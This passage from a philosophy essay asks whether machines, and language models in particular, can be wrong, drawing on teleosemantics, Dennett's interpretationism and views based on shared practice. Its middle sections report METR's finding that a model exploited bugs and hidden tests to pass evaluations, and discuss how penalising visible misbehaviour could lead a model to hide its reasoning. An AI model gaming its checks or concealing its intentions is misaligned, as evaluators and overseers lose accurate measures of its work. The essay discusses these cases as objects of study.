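Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone might be enough in some domains. A network that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may keep track of the position because this helps it predict them. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on sequences of moves from the game Othello, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. This supports the idea that a network can learn from text about what the text describes. But the rules of Othello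 fix which moves are legal, whereas a false sentence about the Danube can still be common in text.

The 2023 version of the paper also counts learning from examples in a prompt, which lasts only as long as the conversation. This case is weaker, since the weights don't change and it is hard to see which state persists because of its success.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A network that receives images may track only patterns of pixels. In a 2026 post about the paper, they add that robots whose training links perception, action and success differ, since some of their states survive because they help to change the world in a particular way.

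In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. A critic could object, for instance, that training's connection with the world comes from the human judges, since they know where the Danube flows and the network only adjusts to what they choose.

Millikan's example of a circus poodle that rides a bicycle bears on this objection. A trainer chose what to reward, and dogs in the wild don't need to ride bicycles, but Millikan says that riding the bicycle is one of the poodle's own biological purposes. So a purpose can belong to a learner even though somebody else chose the reward. But the poodle rides to get food, which it wanted before it was trained. A language model has no earlier purpose that approval serves, so anyone who applies the example to language models must also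 hold, with Dretske and Shea, that learning can create functions by itself.

### Flies or small dark things

In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that some cells in a frog's eye respond to small dark objects moving across its field of view. When these cells fire, the frog snaps, whether the object is a fly or a pellet that somebody has flicked past it. The frog has misrepresented the pellet if the signal means "fly", but it is right if the signal means "small dark moving thing".

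Evolutionary history does not obviously determine which of these meanings is correct. The snapping that kept frogs alive can be described as snapping at flies or as snapping at small dark things, most of which were flies. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle which description is right, because a frog gets the same meals under either.

Teleosemanticists disagree about what the frog's signal means. On Millikan's approach, it means something close to "food", since no frog ever benefited from swallowing a pellet. Karen Neander preferred "small dark moving thing", because that is what the cells respond to, and because a biologist examining a frog that had snapped at a pellet would find nothing wrong with its vision.

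Millikan discusses the same difficulty with the male hoverfly, which chases pebbles and distant birds as well as females. His behaviour fits what she calls the overkill rule, which is to dart after anything that makes an image of about half a degree. She denies that following this rule is one of his purposes, because his ancestors reproduced only when the thing they chased was a female. However, she accepts that he has two purposes, to turn through the right angle and to catch a female. When he chases a bird, he can achieve only the first. This description is sensible, but it doesn't settle which purpose gives his signal its content.

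Coelho Mollo and Millière regard such worries about determinacy as misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. This may be reasonable for biologists, who can explain the frog's behaviour under either description. But it doesn't help with the question of correctness, because the frog made a mistake under one description but not the other.

### Likely text

A language model could have been selected for producing likely text, for earning reward or for telling the truth. These usually go together, as flies and small dark things do, but when they differ, whether an output is an error depends on which one the model was selected for.

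Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that likely text and truth separate even when all the training text is true. They asked three popular language models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. To explain such errors, they compare generating statements with judging them. The judge receives a mixture in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are invalid ones chosen at random, and has to say which are which. Any language model can act as judge if we let it accept a statement whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/N, where N is the number of invalid statements. In its simplest form, the result is:

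rate of errors in generating ≥ 2 × rate of errors in judging − (number of valid statements ÷ N) − miscalibration

The miscalibration term is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training text.

Suppose a model has to name someone's birthday and has learned nothing about it, so it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, and the model as judge therefore rejects them all, including the right one. The right date makes up half the items, so the model is mistaken about half of them. Doubling this error rate gives 1, and subtracting 1/364 leaves 99.7 per cent. There is no miscalibration to subtract, because the model accepts nothing. The model's actual rate of naming a wrong date is 364 in 365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

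A model that only repeated one true sentence would make no errors, but it would be severely miscalibrated, and training on prediction tends to remove miscalibration. So the better a model matches the probabilities of text, the less it can avoid false statements about facts it has no way of learning. If predicting text were its only function, the wrong birthday would not be a failure. A teleosemanticist who wants to call it a failure has to find some other function.

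The theorem does not supply that function, because it takes the division into valid and invalid statements as given. We could put "68 + 57 = 5" on the valid side and the proof would still work. *Innovation* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which has no semantic notion of truth. In that framework, a "fact" is a statement that the source of the training text could produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it makes a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

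### Reward and truth

Later training does not supply the missing function, because judges reward the answers they believe to be accurate. A judge who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward "Sydney" as much as a better-informed judge would reward "Canberra". This makes truth a worse candidate for the function than it was in Millikan's example. Chasing a bird never gave a hoverfly offspring, but a false answer that convinces a judge does strengthen the states that produced it. Millikan's test looks for what the successes had in common. All the rewarded answers had the judge's approval but only most of them were true, so by that test the function is to win approval.

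A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the judges approved of most answers because they were true, so an explanation that left truth out would be incomplete. Different parts of a network may also have different functions, just as the hoverfly has different purposes. A state deep in the network might have the function of tracking where the Danube goes, while the whole network has the function of pleasing judges. Researchers can test what information such a state carries and how it affects the output, but to establish its function they would also need to know why training kept it.

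Kalai and colleagues argue that common scoring methods make matters worse. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a guess with a one per cent chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so developers who select for such scores select for guessing. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75 per cent.

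Automatic checks can replace fallible judges, but a system can also pass a check without doing the task. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had done this in an evaluation. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. METR counts this as cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows.

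| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The model's behaviour is the same in every row, and only the scoring differs, much as the two descriptions of the 8-bit adder had the same voltages but differed on whether 44 was correct. But people wrote rules for these tasks, so the exploits are failures on the designer-and-user view.

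A teleosemanticist cares about what the model's training rewarded, which the evaluation does not show. METR warns that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. If a check used in training accepted an exploit, training rewarded that exploit, and the states behind it may have been doing what training selected them to do. The cheating would then meet the model's own standard even though it violated the testers'.

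Punishing the exploits may not settle which standard training supplies. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, because such training would pressure the model to hide its intentions. A model penalised for visible misbehaviour could avoid the penalty by behaving well or by hiding what it does, and both earn the same reward as long as nobody catches it.

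In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a language model's states may be partly or wholly "alien", matching no human concept. Even alien content would refute the strong claim, since a state that can misrepresent anything has a standard of its own. But it would not show that the model was wrong about the Danube. For that, the model's state would need a function tied to truth about rivers, and whether it has one depends on how well the judges and checks tracked the truth during training.

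### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, goes to Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy. Davidson denied that Swampman could mean anything by the sounds he made, because Swampman had never learned any words.

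Teleosemantics has the same consequence, for a broader reason. None of Swampman's parts or states exists because of anything it did in the past, so his states have no selected functions and are not about anything. If he writes "68 + 57 = 5", he has made no mistake. Even his heart does not have the function of pumping blood. Most people find this hard to believe of someone who would talk and act just as Davidson did, although the similar conclusion about Wittgenstein's accidental calculating machine seems less strange.

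Millikan had already accepted in 1984 that an accidental double of herself would have no beliefs or hopes. David Papineau defended this answer by comparing teleosemantics with the discovery that water is H₂O. Chemists were explaining the stuff in our rivers, so we don't refute them by imagining a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition. Likewise, teleosemantics is a theory of what beliefs actually are, and there are no Swampmen, so imagining one doesn't refute the theory. The comparison helps only if history explains something about real believers that their present workings don't, and a critic will point out that the same brain produces the same movements whatever its past.

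One reply to this criticism is that history explains why a real person's success is not luck, even if it adds nothing to the explanation of how the person's legs move. Davidson could find his house because he had learned where it was. When Swampman walks to the same door, the match between his brain and the street plan is pure luck.

Shea's account makes the consequence easier to accept. On this account, Swampman starts without content but begins to learn at once, and whatever helps him avoid traffic or find food soon acquires a function. He would therefore be incapable of error for only a short time. The same would hold for the calculating machine only if it could learn, and an ordinary calculator cannot.

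When a company copies a trained network's weights onto another computer, the copy has those weights because they did well in training, so it shares the original's history and is not a Swampman. Swampman's true counterpart would be a network with randomly set weights that happened to match a trained network's exactly. It would produce the same sentence about the Danube and the Baltic, and readers would still call the sentence false, because they would read it as English. But according to teleosemantics, only the trained network would have misrepresented anything, though nobody could tell the two apart by inspecting their weights.

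Those who find this absurd have to say what makes the duplicate right or wrong from its first moment. If they appeal only to how it works now, they must reject step 4 of the argument and answer Kripke. They could instead appeal to how anyone who met Swampman would understand him, argue with him and correct his sums without asking where he came from.

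## The view that successful interpretation supplies the standard

Anyone who met Swampman would soon make sense of him. She would expect him to go to Davidson's house at dinner time and, if he said that 68 and 57 make 5, to correct himself once he had checked. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that having beliefs requires nothing more than this. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) argues that if we can predict a system's behaviour reliably and in great variety by treating it as a rational believer, it is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". This definition allows some of the system's beliefs to be false and requires no particular history. Philosophers call views of this kind interpretationism.

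### The intentional stance

Dennett describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we work out its behaviour from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it has a certain design and will behave accordingly. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but they would need the physical stance to predict what it would do if it were filled with liquid helium. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

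The basic rule is to attribute the beliefs that the system ought to have. In practice, this mostly means assuming that it believes the truths that matter to its interests and lie within its experience. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will involve mostly true beliefs. For example, a man in a bar falsely believes that there is a snake on the next stool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one and that the stool is only a yard away.

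A view like this has to exclude some things, or everything will count as a believer. We could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and then correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett rejects this case because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs to fit, so we learned nothing new by taking the intentional stance.

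He is more willing to credit thermostats with a handful of very thin beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. But the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states concern a boiler only because someone has attached it to one. If we give it an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying fuel, it becomes much harder to find anything else it could be regulating. For a system as complicated as a person, only one interpretation will work in practice, although others always remain possible in principle.

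This view is compatible with the weak claim, because two thermostats with the same workings can have states about different things, depending on what they are attached to. But it contradicts the strong claim, because it allows a machine to have false beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behavior well enough.

### A coin machine moved to Panama

Dennett's best-known example is the coin detector in an American drinks machine. He calls it a "two-bitser", because "two bits" is slang for 25 cents. When someone inserts a quarter, the detector goes into a state called Q and accepts the coin. Certain worthless metal discs also put it into state Q, and we call this a mistake. Dennett thinks it is a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters-or-discs, only because of what its designers, owners and users want from it.

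Now suppose someone moves the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines cannot tell US quarters from quarter-balboas dated between 1966 and 1984. Although nothing inside the machine has changed, it is now there to collect balboas, so accepting a US quarter is a mistake, just as accepting a balboa was in the United States.

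It may be unclear what state Q means when the machine accepts its first balboa. Dennett thinks this depends on why the machine is in Panama. If the local drinks company chose it because it could detect balboas, its first acceptance is correct. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will acquire a meaning once somebody notices that the machine is useful.

Searle, Dretske and Kripke could accept all of this, since they think a machine's intentionality is derived from people, but they disagree with Dennett about people's own intentionality. Suppose Jones travels to a planet with animals called schmorses, which only a trained biologist with special equipment could tell from horses. He looks at one and has the thought he would normally have on seeing a horse. Dennett's opponents say that Jones either mistakenly believes he is seeing a horse or correctly believes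 he is seeing a schmorse, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett replies that when both interpretations fit equally well, there is no further fact about which belief Jones has.

Dennett says the same about a tribe who use the word "glug" for the explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. When visitors show them acetylene, they call it glug too. They are mistaken if the word means methane, but right if it means any gas of that general kind. Nothing they have said or done so far favours either meaning, so Dennett concludes that it is indeterminate whether they have made a mistake. After a chemistry lesson they would have to choose a meaning, but their choice would not reveal what they had meant all along.

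Dennett treats people like the coin machine because natural selection designed us, and there is no manual stating what our parts are for. He agrees with Millikan that functions come from selection but denies that selection always determines exactly one function. Even a designer's stated purpose does not determine what an object is for, because someone who sets out to make a pocket watch may produce something useless as a watch but superb as a paperweight. So when the frog snaps at a pellet, there may be no deeper fact about whether its signal means "fly" or "small dark thing", or about whether the frog has made a mistake.

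### Whether the correctness lies in the interpreter

If a machine makes mistakes only when someone takes the intentional stance toward it, the mistakes may seem to depend on the interpreter rather than the machine. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* notes that critics have attacked, "often intemperately", the idea that intentionality depends on a stance we can choose whether to take. A being clever enough to predict everything from physics would never need the stance, so it might never find a mistake.

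Dennett answers that we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but not whether it works. He imagines Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body, and so predict exactly how the broker's fingers will move on the telephone as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. But the broker could have moved his fingers in countless other ways, or someone else could have placed the order, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians do not see this, they are missing something real.

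In another example, a Martian and a human overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. She says her caller is coming home within the hour with the boss and asks him to buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating what will happen at every junction on the route.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. Listing the colour of every dot in a picture of 900 black or white dots, for example, takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few flaws, saying "ten black, ten white, and so on" and then listing the exceptions takes fewer. The intentional stance gives short descriptions of this kind for behaviour, and we can check how good they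 are by betting on them. Dennett remarks that no one has got rich by betting on astrologers' patterns, only by selling them.

This is a good answer to the charge that interpreters can say whatever they like, but it does not guarantee that there is only one pattern. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who have different theories about what Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict her behavior well, but they fail on different occasions. When Brown wrongly predicts that she will order the steak, he treats the error as noise, and Jones does the same with his own errors. If neither can improve his theory by studying these errors, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

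In a footnote, Dennett considers two people who agree about everything a device will do but think it is running different programs. Each thinks it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are the errors. Dennett says the question of which program it is really running has no answer. The 8-bit adder that gives 44 for 200 + 100 is a similar case, except that on one interpretation it makes no errors. Kripke found this kind of conclusion intolerable for people, but Dennett accepts it for both people and machines.

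So whether an output departs from a given pattern is objective, but the choice of a pattern to judge it by may not be. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program can do the interpreting. This test would probably rule out interpreting a rock as playing chess, since the program that translated the rock's states into moves would have to do nearly all the computing. But it would not settle whether 44 is a mistake, because both interpretations of the adder are short.

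### A losing move at chess

Interpretationism could fail in a more basic way. If the best interpretation is the one that makes the most sense of a system's behaviour, any apparent mistake might be a reason to change the interpretation. Whatever the system did would then be right, as with the man who writes "S" in his diary.

Suppose a chess program takes a pawn with its queen, and a few turns later its opponent traps the queen and wins. The program may have wanted to win and wrongly judged that the pawn was safe to take. It may instead have wanted to lose, or have been playing a variant of chess in which the aim is to give pieces away. This move alone does not favour any of these interpretations.

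When a chess program makes a move that loses its queen, its other moves can still show that it is trying to win. In other positions, it moves its queen away from attack and captures undefended pieces. Dennett points out that a chess player usually has many legal moves but only about half a dozen worth considering. An interpreter who assumes that the program wants to win can therefore rule out most of its options in advance, whereas one who decides that it wants to lose will predict the next game badly. It is better to keep the assumption that the program wants to win and attribute a false belief to it. The losing move is then a mistake by a standard that does not depend on that move, since the rules of chess determine that the queen is lost and hundreds of other moves show the program's goal.

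The false belief also has the kind of explanation that Dennett asks for. Suppose the program examines every line of play to a depth of six turns, and the trap closes on the eighth. It was right about the position and about everything up to the sixth turn. Attributing the mistake to the program helps the interpreter predict that it will fall into other traps that close after the sixth turn.

We could instead say that the program's goal is to reach the position that scores best after six turns. The losing move achieves this goal, as does every other move the program makes. Dennett could reply that this description is harder to use. To predict a move with it, we would have to repeat the program's calculation, whereas anyone who knows chess can see roughly what a player who wants to win will do. He regards the choice between such descriptions as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, which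 people may settle according to their needs. If he is right, an opponent who calls the move a blunder and an engineer checking the code who calls it correct have not overlooked any fact about the program.

Dennett can distinguish a bad move from a breakdown more firmly. He imagines a chess computer inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one rule. A cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are on, and otherwise turns off. The computer would take up about ten trillion cells, and a screen showing them all would be about three kilometres across. Anyone who recognised it as a chess player could predict its next move by working out the best move for White, without calculating the state of any cell.

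Such a prediction might fail because the program plays badly or because debris drifting across the grid has broken the computer. The same rule governs every cell in both cases. But we can still treat the computer as a chess player after a bad move, whereas after a breakdown we have to go back to making predictions from the cells. This roughly matches Turing's distinction between errors of conclusion and errors of functioning.

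On this view, regular errors are harder to count as mistakes than rare ones. The Pentium's wrong answers were rare, so "it divides, with a few exceptions" describes the chip well, and the exceptions count as mistakes. For the joke-shop calculator, "it quadds" is a short description with no exceptions, so its answer of 5 is correct under the best interpretation. Smith regularly forgets to carry, but he also counts his change and complains if it is short, so it is reasonable to say that he means addition and gets it wrong. Regular errors are therefore easier to count as mistakes when a system's behaviour is more varied.

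### Interpreting language models

Language models behave in far more varied ways than calculators. If a model writes that the Danube flows into the Baltic, an interpreter can check whether it would also recommend the Danube as a route to Sweden. If its answers fit together, she has reason to attribute a false belief to it. But if it names the Black Sea when someone rewords the question, no single belief predicts its answers.

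In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that systems like ChatGPT are "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agents", with understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They reject arguments that start from low-level details, such as the argument that a model is just a predictor of words. They leave consciousness out of their case and describe their approach as evidential, not functionalist. This suggests a difference from Dennett, since successful interpretation can be evidence that a system has beliefs even if it isn't what having beliefs consists in.

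*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that people's judgments about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions. If so, the fact that users readily attribute beliefs to a chatbot is, by itself, little evidence that it has them. Dennett's test is more demanding because it requires attributions to help predict behaviour, and an attribution made out of habit may predict nothing.

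Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious. They argue that language models have internal states that represent the world, but that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. Their test is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as attempts to reach goals. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive, so they do not attribute beliefs to the models, though they do not rule out that a machine could have them.

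The case is stronger for language agents, in which a program gives a language model a memory and lets it plan and act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that every viable interpretationist theory implies that such agents have beliefs and desires. It distinguishes pure interpretationism from supplemented versions, which add a condition. One reason to add one is that a pure version might attribute beliefs to thermometers. But if the added condition concerned history, Swampman would again have no beliefs.

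An agent can also have beliefs and desires without it being clear which ones. When GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's tests, an interpreter could have said that it wanted to do the task and made a mistake, or that it wanted a passing score and succeeded. In runs without exploits, the two interpretations predict much the same behaviour. The second also predicts the exploits, which is a reason to prefer it, but it implies that the exploits were not mistakes.

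*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Chalmers, proposes a method that would also use facts about the system's internal workings. A "thought logging" system would take a description of an AI system's algorithms, "perhaps along with relevant environmental facts", and list what the AI system believes, wants and so on from moment to moment. Chalmers uses the broader term "generalized propositional attitudes" and is open to including unfamiliar attitudes, so an entry in the log need not record a belief in the ordinary sense. Nobody has a complete log of this kind, even for a human being.

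The "perhaps" matters for the argument about machines because step 4 would be wrong if the algorithms alone determined that a model believed something false about the Danube. The model's workings would then supply a standard of correctness. Step 4 would hold if the log also had to draw on facts about rivers and about how the model came to write about them. Dennett's thermostat example suggests that the log would need such facts, since nothing inside the device determines that its states are about a boiler.

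An interpreter can attribute a false belief to a chess program that lacks the concept of error. Davidson, who also explained belief through interpretation, thought this was not enough for the program to have beliefs, because a believer must have that concept.

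## The view that only participants in a shared practice can be right or wrong

Davidson thought that a believer must have the concept of error. Several philosophers think that people get this concept by correcting one another, and that only those who take part in such a practice can be right or wrong. Kripke's "sceptical solution" to the quus puzzle is the simplest view of this kind. Kripke accepts the sceptic's conclusion and asks instead when people are entitled to say that a speaker means addition, and what use it is to say so.

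A teacher will say that a pupil has grasped addition once the pupil's answers agree often enough with the ones the teacher would give. If the pupil answers 5 to 68 + 57, the teacher corrects her, and if she goes on giving such answers, the teacher will deny that she has grasped addition. Other people accept those who pass these tests as adders and rely on them. A grocer selling five apples, for example, expects the customer to count as he does. A person on her own can only answer as she is inclined to, like the man who writes "S" in his diary, but other people can compare her answer with theirs.

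Kripke did not think this ruled out Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island. He says that if we describe Crusoe as following rules, we are taking him into our community and applying our criteria to him. It is hard to see why we couldn't do the same for a machine. A shopkeeper may test a calculator on sums she can do and then rely on it for the rest. If people began to say that the calculator means addition, and found this as useful as saying it of pupils, the sceptical solution would offer no deeper fact to prove them wrong. It therefore gives little support to the strong claim. To exclude machines, a philosopher has to say what membership of the community requires beyond giving the expected answers.

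### Commitment, care and surprise

The American philosopher Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), compares a person who reports that a ball is red with a parrot that squawks "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as the person, and a thermometer is just as reliable about temperature. But only the person commits herself to other claims, such as that the ball is coloured and is not green, and must give a reason if somebody doubts her. Brandom describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping, in which speakers track what each of them is committed to and whether they are entitled to it.

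Unlike the parrot, a language model will readily add that a red ball is coloured and not green. But on Brandom's account, producing the right further sentences is not enough, because a speaker has a commitment only within a practice in which people acknowledge commitments and hold one another to them.

John Haugeland, another American philosopher, thought that even this was not enough. In "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998), he argues that to get things right or wrong, one must be committed to the standards that define a subject and refuse to tolerate results that those standards exclude. Suppose two chess players notice that a bishop started on a white square but is now on a black one. No legal series of moves could have put it there, so they have to find the mistake or admit that they are no longer playing chess. In an earlier essay, Haugeland had written that the trouble with artificial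 intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn".

A chess program can detect an illegal position and refuse to continue, so Haugeland has to distinguish detecting an error from caring about it. Players show that they care by rechecking the moves and, if necessary, abandoning the game. A machine might do all this, even when it interferes with its other goals. If caring also requires a feeling, the argument depends on whether machines can be conscious, and its defenders would have to explain why correctness requires consciousness.

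Davidson argues in "Rational Animals" (1982) that a creature has no beliefs unless it has the concept of belief. He discusses an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog barks up the oak. Davidson denies that the dog has the false belief that the cat is in the oak, though most people would say it does. Someone who thinks he has a coin in his pocket, and finds the pocket empty, may be surprised. Surprise involves noticing that what he believed differs from how things are, and for this he needs the concept of a belief as something that can be false. Davidson held that a creature gets this concept by communicating with others about things they all respond to.

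Davidson's description of surprise is plausible, but it does not by itself show that a creature incapable of surprise has no beliefs. A critic can say that the dog makes a mistake but cannot recognise it as one. Dennett and the teleosemanticists both allow mistakes of this kind.

### How correction gets going

Explaining rule-following by correction may seem circular, because people who correct one another are apparently following rules already. Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, tries to avoid this circularity by imagining creatures much like us who do not yet follow any rules, and asking how their ordinary habits could lead them to start following rules.

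To begin with, these creatures respond to patterns as animals do. A pigeon can learn to peck at triangular doors of any colour. Pettit is willing to say that the pigeon believes a door is triangular, and he says the same of a simple robot built to do the same task. So he requires less for belief than Davidson does. But neither the pigeon nor the robot can think about triangularity itself, or try to judge correctly whether a door has it.

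Pettit's creatures also act together. To hunt as a group, they have to think about the kind of animal they are after, and it helps to have a name for it, such as "tigroo". At this stage, if two of them disagree about whether something is a tigroo, they may leave the disagreement unresolved. Each uses the word as she is inclined to, and nothing yet counts as using it wrongly.

This changes once they teach one another. A teacher and a learner assume that they are looking for the same kind of animal, so if they disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. They look for something that interfered, such as distance or poor eyesight. The easiest method is to ask other people and presume that whoever is in the minority is wrong. After enough cases, they know what tends to interfere and can often find the mistake without asking others. Each can now try to use "tigroo" correctly, knowing that she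 may fail.

People rarely make a conscious effort of this kind. Pettit compares them to a cowboy who lets his cattle find their own way but will step in if one strays. Someone who mistakes a pepper for a tomato will notice when she bites into it, and will then look more carefully. So a person can follow a rule even if her answer comes to her automatically, as long as she is ready to check it when something seems wrong. An ordinary calculator is not ready to check its answers in this way.

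Pettit also partly specifies the history that Proudfoot says a rule-following machine must have. That history would have to include teaching and correction. But Pettit describes only one way of coming to follow rules. In a footnote, he allows that a person on her own might notice that her responses vary, work out what disturbs them and correct for it, though he thinks this unlikely. A robot with several sensors could perhaps do the same.

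### Learning norms from text and from feedback

In *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, Schlangen (2022) distinguished "norm conformance" from "norm participation". A program that captions photographs conforms to the norm for "tiger" if it produces the word when the picture shows a tiger. To participate in the norm, a speaker must be able to treat it as a reason, appeal to it when someone challenges her, and dispute it. If she calls a leopard a tiger, a friend can point out that tigers have stripes and leopards have spots, and she can accept the correction or dispute it.

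People in conversation often need a repair, an exchange that sorts out a problem of understanding. Schlangen cites a study in which about half of what children aged 12 to 18 months tried to say led to a repair. In another study, which compared several languages, speakers attempted one about once every 1.4 minutes. Occasionally a dispute over a word goes to court. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, though botanists class them as fruit.

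Someone might object that a sufficiently accurate system would never need to repair anything. Schlangen replies that this assumes a single correct set of norms that a system could find in its data, which is unlikely for a word like "weed". The reply is good if the system can only apply labels. But current language models can argue at length about whether a dandelion is a weed, so the reply doesn't show that they fail to participate in the practice.

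In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Gubelmann (2024) agrees with Brandom that words get their meaning from norms of use, but draws a more favourable conclusion about language models. People who observe these norms leave patterns in what they write, and Gubelmann argues that a model can infer the norms from the patterns. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the islanders. Bender and Koller think it would fail if the other islander asked how to fend off a bear with sticks, because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks. Gubelmann replies that the octopus could give good advice if it had also listened to two islanders who talked only about fighting bears with sticks.

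*Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) likewise takes Gubelmann's argument to rest on the traces that norms leave in training data. Those traces might be enough for a model to learn what the norms are, but learning a norm is different from being subject to it. A historian can work out the rules of a medieval court from its records without being bound by them. Gubelmann leaves open whether language models understand meaning.

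Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, attribute to Gubelmann the stronger claim that training on human feedback brings a model into a norm-governed practice. They reply that taking part in norms requires experience, intentionality and accountability. On their view, people use language models within human practices, but the models do not participate in them.

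Training on feedback resembles teaching, but the correction goes only one way. Pettit's learners can eventually correct their teachers, whereas a model that gives the right answer to a mistaken judge gets a lower score. Floridi and his co-authors are less convincing when they require intentionality, because whether a machine's outputs can be about anything is part of the dispute. It is easier to say what accountability would involve.

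### Four conditions for taking part

Between them, these philosophers suggest that a participant must do four things:

- accept correction from others
- correct others in turn
- give reasons when someone asks for them
- bear the consequences of being wrong

Language models accept correction in some sense. If a user points out that the Danube flows into the Black Sea, a model can revise its answer for the rest of the conversation, and further training can change its weights permanently. Pettit adds that his creatures defer to the majority because they want to find out whether something is a tigroo, not for the sake of agreement. A model that gave way to every objection would not meet this condition. Experiments can show whether a particular model gives way to every objection, and developers could in principle train one that gives way only to good ones.

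Models also correct people, for example by finding mistakes in a programmer's code. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, denies that this makes them participants. He argues that in an exchange between a person and a language model, only the person enforces correctness, because only she decides whether to accept an output. He extends this to conventions that language models develop among themselves, which he thinks count as norms only if people adopt them at some stage. But a programmer who checks a model's objection and rewrites her code has accepted a correction. If the authority to correct others depends on their accepting it, people can give that authority to a machine.

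Models readily give reasons, but the reasons may have little to do with how they reached their answers. Fenoglio discusses research on whether models can report their own internal states, including an experiment that found they could do so only to a limited extent and very unreliably. He thinks even accurate reports would not be enough, because a system can describe the causes of its behaviour without committing itself to anything. This extends Brandom's point about the parrot to a system that can also report what caused its response.

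The fourth condition is the hardest for present systems to meet. Schlangen says a system cannot "suffer the consequences" of its claims, so the organisation that deploys it has to take responsibility for them. Fenoglio says the consequences of acting on an output fall on the people who endorsed and deployed it. This seems right under present arrangements. If a shop's chatbot promises a refund that the shop doesn't offer, any dispute will be between the customer and the shop.

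But consequences do not have to be painful. Brandom imagines a community in which people may enter a certain hut only if they show the right kind of leaf. The community might beat offenders with sticks, or it might only take away a permission by barring them from a festival. People could similarly stop taking an unreliable model's word about rivers, though Haugeland would ask whether the model cared.

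Fenoglio says that the asymmetry between people and language models holds however capable the models become, because standing in a practice is a position that others confer, not an ability. He leaves open whether future institutions could confer it on artificial systems. His argument therefore shows that capability alone does not make a machine a participant, which is close to the weak claim. The same is true of people, since nobody becomes a judge just by knowing the law. Companies can already own property and be defendants in court, although the people behind a company always bear its losses.

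### Two networks with a code of their own

If a practice need not include humans, machines might share one among themselves. Researchers on emergent language study how artificial agents that start without words learn to communicate because it helps them with a task. Wu and Xiao (2026) ran such an experiment in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*. They were studying structures relevant to consciousness, but one of their results is about how an agent responds when its message goes wrong.

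They trained pairs of small neural networks on a game of ten steps. Each agent has a private number (0, 1 or 2), which it sees only at the start, and a second number called its context. At every step it must choose one action that depends on its own private number and another that depends on its partner's. The correct choice for the partner's number is:

(partner's number + own context + step) mod 3

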